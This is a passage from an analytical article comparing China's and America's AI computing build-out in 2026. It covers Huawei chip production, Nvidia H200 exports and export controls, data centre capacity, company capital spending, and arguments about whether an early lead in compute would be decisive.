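SemiAnalysis thought China could make enough processors for 5 million Ascends. If the memory shortage ended and Huawei could finish them all, they would equal roughly 3.8 million H100s, or a sixth of Nvidia's 2026 output, since a 910C has about three-quarters of the rated speed of an H100. In an optimistic case for 2030, Epoch AI assumed that China would have 18 times as much wafer capacity for HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, still at most 18 percent of what Nvidia might make in 2028. Such volumes would be a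 real change for China but would not be enough to outbuild the United States.

Counting other Chinese chipmakers raises the total only a little. Epoch AI assumes Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of Chinese AI computing production, so adding Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and the rest would bring 2026 output to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The other chipmakers also compete with Huawei for CXMT's memory, so part of their growth would come at Huawei's expense.

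Linking more chips into one system helps more with weak chips than with a shortage of chips. Huawei planned to ship the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which connects up to 8,192 chips, in late 2026. It suits models that divide their work among many specialised parts, because each chip can hold fewer parts. But Huawei can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection at that size, so shared links can delay traffic between distant chips. Huawei has not published the network measurements that would show how serious these delays are. Each full SuperPoD also needs 8,192 chips, so Huawei's entire 2026 output would fill about 180 SuperPoDs.

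### Chips bought, smuggled and rented

China could get more computing power sooner by importing chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but in December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has about the same processing power as the H100 but faster memory. McGuire calculated that importing 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Each chip would need about 1.4 kW including overheads, so 3 million would need just over 4 GW, which China could easily supply.

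Washington approved ten buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, but its rules conflicted with Beijing's. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that American regulators required Chinese customers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing told companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their overseas operations. In July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*.

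ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, this left companies with chips in Hong Kong, which could not power them. Chinese companies ran short of electricity there only because they had to keep most of the chips outside the mainland.

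By early November about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. The stockpile has roughly two-thirds of the computing power of all the chips Huawei was expected to produce that year. China's chip shortage is therefore partly the choice of its government, which wants companies to depend less on American technology.

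China may not keep the option of buying licensed Nvidia chips. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of them to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Chinese companies have looked for other sources of chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that export rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. That is nearly three times the AI chip revenue Huawei expected for 2026, though the cards may not all be delivered. AsiaOne reports that the price of a server with eight H200s on the unofficial market roughly tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan. This increase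 is at least as good evidence that chips are scarce in China as flat electricity prices are that power was not scarce in America.

Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries, but this makes no use of China's electricity, since a chip in Malaysia runs on Malaysian power. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule that the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) describes as blocking Chinese AI firms' remote access to advanced chips. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule restricts sales to outside operators' data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) lists these as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil.

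Congress may restrict chip sales further. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) connects the push for legislation to the resignation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who had lobbied for the H200 sales. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One, which Congress had not yet passed, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.

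### Whether 7-nanometre chips are enough

Aschenbrenner's premise was that China could make 7-nanometre chips and that these were good enough for AI. His main example, the Ascend 910B, turned out to be poor evidence that China could make them. Patel and colleagues report that every 910B and 910C obtained by the American government and outside laboratories contained TSMC processors. The claim about China's manufacturing has since become more accurate, because the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes the 950PR on its own 7-nanometre process.

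Such chips are good enough to run advanced models. The Chinese company DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Ascends, and Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek's infrastructure runs on them. Training models on them is harder. When DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascends, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

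Aschenbrenner was nearly right about cost. He thought Nvidia's best chip gave two to three times as much performance for the money, and Epoch AI puts the 2026 gap at about 3.4 times, assuming Huawei's 950DT costs $20,000. The technical gap is growing faster. Export controls on chipmaking machines will probably keep SMIC at 5 to 7 nanometres until the end of the decade, while TSMC aims to reach 1.6 nanometres by 2028. On paper, Nvidia's best chip is about 7 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2026, and Epoch AI expects that to reach 17.5 times in 2027. Huawei hopes to compensate by stacking layers of processors, but does not plan to do this in an Ascend chip until 2030.

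So a 7-nanometre chip is good enough to be worth building, but Aschenbrenner's conclusion also required China to build enormous numbers of them. All the Ascend chips Huawei was expected to make in 2026 would together have about 60 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2. Aschenbrenner's footnotes had allowed for a chip shortage, and the United States made one more likely by adding high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to its export controls six months after he published the essay.

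## 2026: what each country has built, and why China spends less

The Ascend chips Huawei is making in 2026 need about 3 GW of data centre capacity, including cooling. China already has several times that much. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the country's data centre capacity at over 24 GW by the end of the year, against 56 GW in the United States.

### Counting data centres

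Everlyn and her colleagues at SemiAnalysis tracked more than 1,000 Chinese facilities belonging to over 60 operators, identified the tenants, and estimated when each site would deliver its capacity. Projects with a delivery date would add about 20 GW to the 24 GW, and other announced projects would add about 30 GW more.

Published estimates of China's capacity had differed by a factor of 15, which the analysts blame on poor disclosure. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and the largest tenant, is private. Several of the largest landlords have never listed shares, and most records are in Chinese. Inconsistent definitions probably widened the spread, since one analyst might count only finished halls for rent while another counts every telecom company's server room.

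SemiAnalysis sells its database, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with other estimates, but its total is plausible. With its 15 GW for the rest of Asia-Pacific added, the region has 39 GW. The property firm JLL put the region at 32 GW in September, according to Xinhua's *AI boom drives power demand as Asia-Pacific data center capacity to double* (2026).

Forecasts for 2030 differ more. JLL expects 57 GW of data-centre capacity across all of Asia-Pacific. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects China's data centres alone to use 774 TWh that year, about 6 percent of national consumption, according to Business Standard's *China's data centres to consume more power than South Korea by 2030* (2026). That is an average draw of 88 GW, but China would have only about 74 GW of capacity even if it finished every project SemiAnalysis found, including those with no completion date.

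DIGITIMES's *In US-China AI data center race, America's 118 GW capacity forecast* (2026) forecasts that the United States will have 118 GW of data center capacity by 2030 and keep a substantial lead. The US figure is about 1.6 times China's 74 GW.

These totals include ordinary servers for websites, payments and storage, so they are a poor guide to AI computing. By July 2026 Epoch AI had identified more than 60 very large AI data centres, finished or under construction. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that only three of the top 60 were in China.

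Inner Mongolia's computing capacity nearly quadrupled in under two years, to 363,000 petaflops in August, according to Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). An H100 delivers about one petaflop at the 16-bit precision common in training, so if the official figure uses the same precision, the whole region has about a quarter of the computing power of Colossus 2.

### What the companies spend

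In June, *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), put the largest American technology companies' 2026 spending on computing clusters at about $670 billion. By the end of October, four companies alone had told investors to expect $720–740 billion of capital spending. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026).

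| Company | Capex | Period | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 2026, guidance | whole company, including warehouses |
| Google | $195–205 billion | 2026, guidance | whole company |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | 2026, guidance | whole company |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | 2026, guidance | whole company |
| ByteDance | up to $70 billion | 2026, under consideration | data centres and other AI infrastructure |
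| Tencent | $25 billion | January–September 2026 | computing equipment, data centres, land, offices, intellectual property |
| Alibaba | $18 billion | April–September 2026 | whole company |

The ByteDance figure is the least certain because it comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, as reported in 鞭牛士's *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026). They said the figure would be more than double the 2025 total and that the company had discussed $100 billion for 2027. Tencent's total is from 东方财富网's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026), and Alibaba's is from 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026).

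If Tencent and Alibaba keep up their recent pace, each will spend about $35 billion a year. Adding ByteDance brings the total to roughly $140 billion, about a fifth of what the four American companies plan to spend.

The Chinese state's AI spending is harder to measure. State-owned telecom carriers own a third of the country's data centre capacity, and local governments also pay for computing centres, but neither group reports AI spending in a directly comparable form. Even if the state spent as much as the three Chinese companies together, the four American companies would still spend 2.6 times the Chinese total.

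The state's largest relevant budget is for the grid. Everlyn and colleagues report that China's grid companies plan to invest over $746 billion between 2026 and 2030, 40 percent more than in the previous five years. That money will serve every electricity customer in China, and the four American companies will spend nearly as much in 2026 alone.

### How China builds

Since 2022, a national plan called "East Data, West Computing" has steered data centres away from the crowded coast to inland provinces with cheap land and power. Its showcase is Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia under two hours from Beijing by high-speed train. Zhang (2026) reports in *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging* that one development zone there has signed 109 projects worth more than 700 billion yuan (about $104 billion). China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026)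 reports that the energy company Envision has finished what it calls the world's largest single-unit AI computing facility in the city. Both accounts come from Chinese state media, which have reason to promote the project.

Inner Mongolia has strong wind and plenty of sun. A data centre beside a wind farm there can use power that the lines to the coast don't have the capacity to carry. *China Bets on Renewable Energy to Gain an AI Edge* (Liu, 2026) describes how China combines wind, solar and batteries to offer data centres cheaper and more reliable electricity. Some provinces also subsidise power for data centres that use Chinese chips. The subsidies make inefficient chips cheaper to run but don't increase the supply of chips. Water may become a local limit. CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* (2026) raises the question of whether a drought-prone area can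 sustain so many data centres.

Everlyn and colleagues say that China routinely delivers a 100 MW data centre in under 12 months, partly because builders assemble it from factory-made modules. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical large American project takes 24 months from approval to running chips. The two estimates may not cover the same stages of a project. The fastest American builders are much quicker than average, so China's advantage is that its ordinary projects are quick too. OpenAI switched on the first 147 MW of its site in Abilene, Texas, after 13 months, and Colossus 2 reached 946 MW in under 16 months.

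### Empty racks and a shortage of AI computing

In October, 460,000 of the 720,000 server racks in the Ulanqab zone were in operation. Some of the other 260,000 may be new, but vacancy is high across China and landlords compete hard on price, even though AI companies can't find enough suitable space.

Everlyn and colleagues trace this mismatch to the industry's history. Chinese landlords built for many customers who each rented a few racks, while American landlords had long been building campuses of several hundred megawatts for a few very large tenants. A traditional rack supplies a few kilowatts, but a Huawei CloudMatrix rack averages about 35 kW and an Nvidia GB200 rack needs about 146 kW. A hall designed for ordinary servers would need new wiring and cooling to hold either.

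Chinese statistics usually count racks in units of 2.5 kW. On that basis, Ulanqab's idle racks have about 650 MW of capacity, enough to power roughly a quarter of the chips Huawei is making in 2026 if someone refitted the halls.

Local officials keep adding data halls. Chen (2026), in *Backlash vs boom*, reports that the coastal town of Shatian plans to spend 100 billion yuan on a computing park on a barren island by 2030, and that some experts fear overbuilding. Empty halls lose money for whoever paid for them, but they are useful to a country that expects more chips later, so a high vacancy rate alone isn't enough to tell whether building them was wasteful.

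### What could slow the United States

American communities are much less welcoming to data centers. In Virginia, opposition and other obstacles have made large projects risky. In July, Hsiao (2026) wrote in *AI's bottleneck has shifted from chips to infrastructure* that the cancellation of QTS's Digital Gateway project there suggested land, power and local support may now matter as much as chips. CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* (2026) found little such resistance in China, although Chinese residents also have fewer ways to stop a project.

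Texas matters more than any single cancellation because, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, states like it account for much of America's speed. DIGITIMES's *China's AI data center catch-up hinges on three US policy scenarios* (2026) argues that Gina Hinojosa's election as governor in November added uncertainty for projects already facing grid and environmental delays.

In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay would drop the United States from second to fifth among ten countries as a place to build, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. The model does not include China. American companies facing delays at home would probably look to those other countries first, since export controls keep the best chips out of China.

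So far the delays have barely reduced spending. Microsoft cut its 2026 guidance by $5 billion, or 3 percent, because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. The autumn fall in AI shares may reduce spending more, since it makes raising money harder for companies that borrow to build. The October guidance came before the worst of the fall, so it is too early to show whether spending will fall in 2027.

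### Latent capacity or lasting lag

China's low spending has two main interpretations. One is that China could quickly turn its power and construction strength into AI computing once it has the chips. The other is that the gap will last, because money, revenue or technology would hold China back even if electricity were free.

The November earnings calls came close to a natural experiment, because Alibaba's access to chips had changed that week while China's electricity supply had not. On 16 November Washington tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad. Three days later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its long-term computing target and its total investment plan. The investor-education article *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026) identifies the target as 20 GW of data centres.

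Tencent gave a similar account. Its president, Martin Lau, said the restrictions would delay its next AI model and added, "It sets everyone back in China" (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Chinese companies also lease data centres abroad, and Everlyn and colleagues expect these leases to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 GW. Companies with plentiful power at home have little reason to rent so much abroad unless that is where they can get the chips.

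Chips therefore limit Chinese spending now, which both interpretations allow. They differ on what would happen if the chips arrived.

Recent spending supports the latent capacity explanation. Tencent's capex in the third quarter was 81.4 billion yuan, more than six times the unusually low 13 billion of a year earlier. It also paid about 86 billion yuan in advance for computing, according to 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026). A company that pays so far ahead has both the money and the demand. Alibaba's cloud business grew by 53 percent in the latest quarter. The company expects growth of 30 to 45 percent in 2027 and at least 50 percent in 2028, when it hopes to have its own chips in volume. Wu said domestic computing was developing "faster than we expected", according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026).

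Some of the extra spending reflects higher prices rather than more computing. Alibaba's reasons for its increase include more expensive chip components, more computing and the timing of purchases, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). Tencent's management expects equipment prices to fall by 2028.

Chinese technology companies can still finance their AI spending, but it is straining their finances. In the second quarter Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all spent more cash than their businesses brought in, the first time on record that all three had done so. Alibaba's profit fell 76 percent that quarter (TechNode, *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%*, 2026). ByteDance still made a profit of about $20 billion in the first half of the year (The Information, *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*).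 It set out to borrow $20 billion, and banks offered enough for it to raise the loan to $29.6 billion (TechNode, *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan*, 2026).

Even if Tencent and Alibaba had spent all their revenue on computing, they would have fallen far short of American spending. Their combined revenue in the third quarter was about $71 billion, and the four American companies' capex was nearly three times that.

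Building the 20 GW that Alibaba is targeting would cost $1 trillion at the $50 billion per gigawatt that OpenAI's Stargate project budgeted. That is nearly 30 years of Alibaba's current capex. The actual cost would be lower because Chinese construction is cheaper and part of the space would hold ordinary servers, but even a fifth of that price would equal almost six years of capex. Abundant chips would let Chinese companies spend much more than they do now, but catching up would also require state funding or far cheaper chips.

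The spending gap has narrowed as a ratio but widened in dollars. In the third quarter of 2025, the four American companies spent about 17 times as much as Tencent and Alibaba. A year later they spent 11 times as much, but the difference had grown from about $108 billion to $190 billion.

The gap in computing is larger than the gap in spending because Chinese buyers get less for their money. It may also grow in percentage terms, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia by 2028 if it can use only Chinese memory. Spending is moving roughly as the latent-capacity view would suggest, but China's lag in computing looks more likely to last.

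### Whether China needs to spend as much

Chinese companies may also spend less on purpose, by building smaller and more efficient models. The best evidence comes from Tencent, whose strategy chief, James Mitchell, said it could serve its models on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Those chips handle far more text than the company thought possible a year ago, according to 郑 (2026, *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力*).

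Efficiency explains part of the gap, but Chinese companies probably pursued it more because computing power was scarce than by choice. A company content with modest computing power would not have increased its capex sixfold or complained that its next model would be late. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reports that Tencent plans to keep spending at the current pace for another year. American companies can also copy most efficiency gains and apply them to many more chips. Efficient models help China most with everyday use, where the aim is to serve many people cheaply.

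### Why the date matters

*Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that energy is secondary because a country needs power only for the chips it has. The group estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15 percent, and it expected those shares to last through 2027. It expects AI systems to begin rapidly speeding up AI research in 2027 or 2028, which it calls an intelligence explosion. In its view, whoever has the most computing power at that point would gain a lead that power plants built later could not undo.

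The group still puts China just three to six months behind, because it assumes China will combine its chips in one national project. That project would have 10 percent of the world's computing power, compared with 15 to 20 percent for the leading American company. This is a generous assumption, since ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were still building separately in late 2026.

The timetable for Chinese chips partly supports the argument. Alibaba expects its own chips to reach volume production in 2027 or 2028, and Huawei will still have little Chinese-made memory by then. If the decisive advances in AI come in those years, empty data center halls in Ulanqab will contribute almost nothing to them.

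The opposing view is that no single year will decide the contest. If AI models are becoming interchangeable, as Xie argues, the competition will be a long one over who can supply AI most cheaply to the most people. Data centre owners replace chips every three to six years, so most of the equipment that gives the United States its lead in 2026 will need replacing by the early 2030s, while power stations and transmission lines last for decades. Lau also expects American restrictions to speed up the development of China's chip industry, although he is a customer of that industry and has an interest in sounding confident.

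Phillips-Robins and colleagues give a reason to doubt that an early lead would fade so easily. Companies with more computing train better models, which bring in more customers and revenue and help build the next models. If that cycle is strong, American companies could buy each new generation of chips with the profits from the last. But if competitors can soon match the best models at a lower price, those profits will shrink, and China's cheap, quick construction will matter more.

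The AI Futures Project accepts much of this. It agrees that China "will be in a strong position" if the intelligence explosion doesn't come until the 2030s. It thinks China could make large numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s if the United States keeps enforcing its export controls loosely, but perhaps not until the late 2030s if the United States enforces them strictly and extends them to chipmaking equipment and parts.
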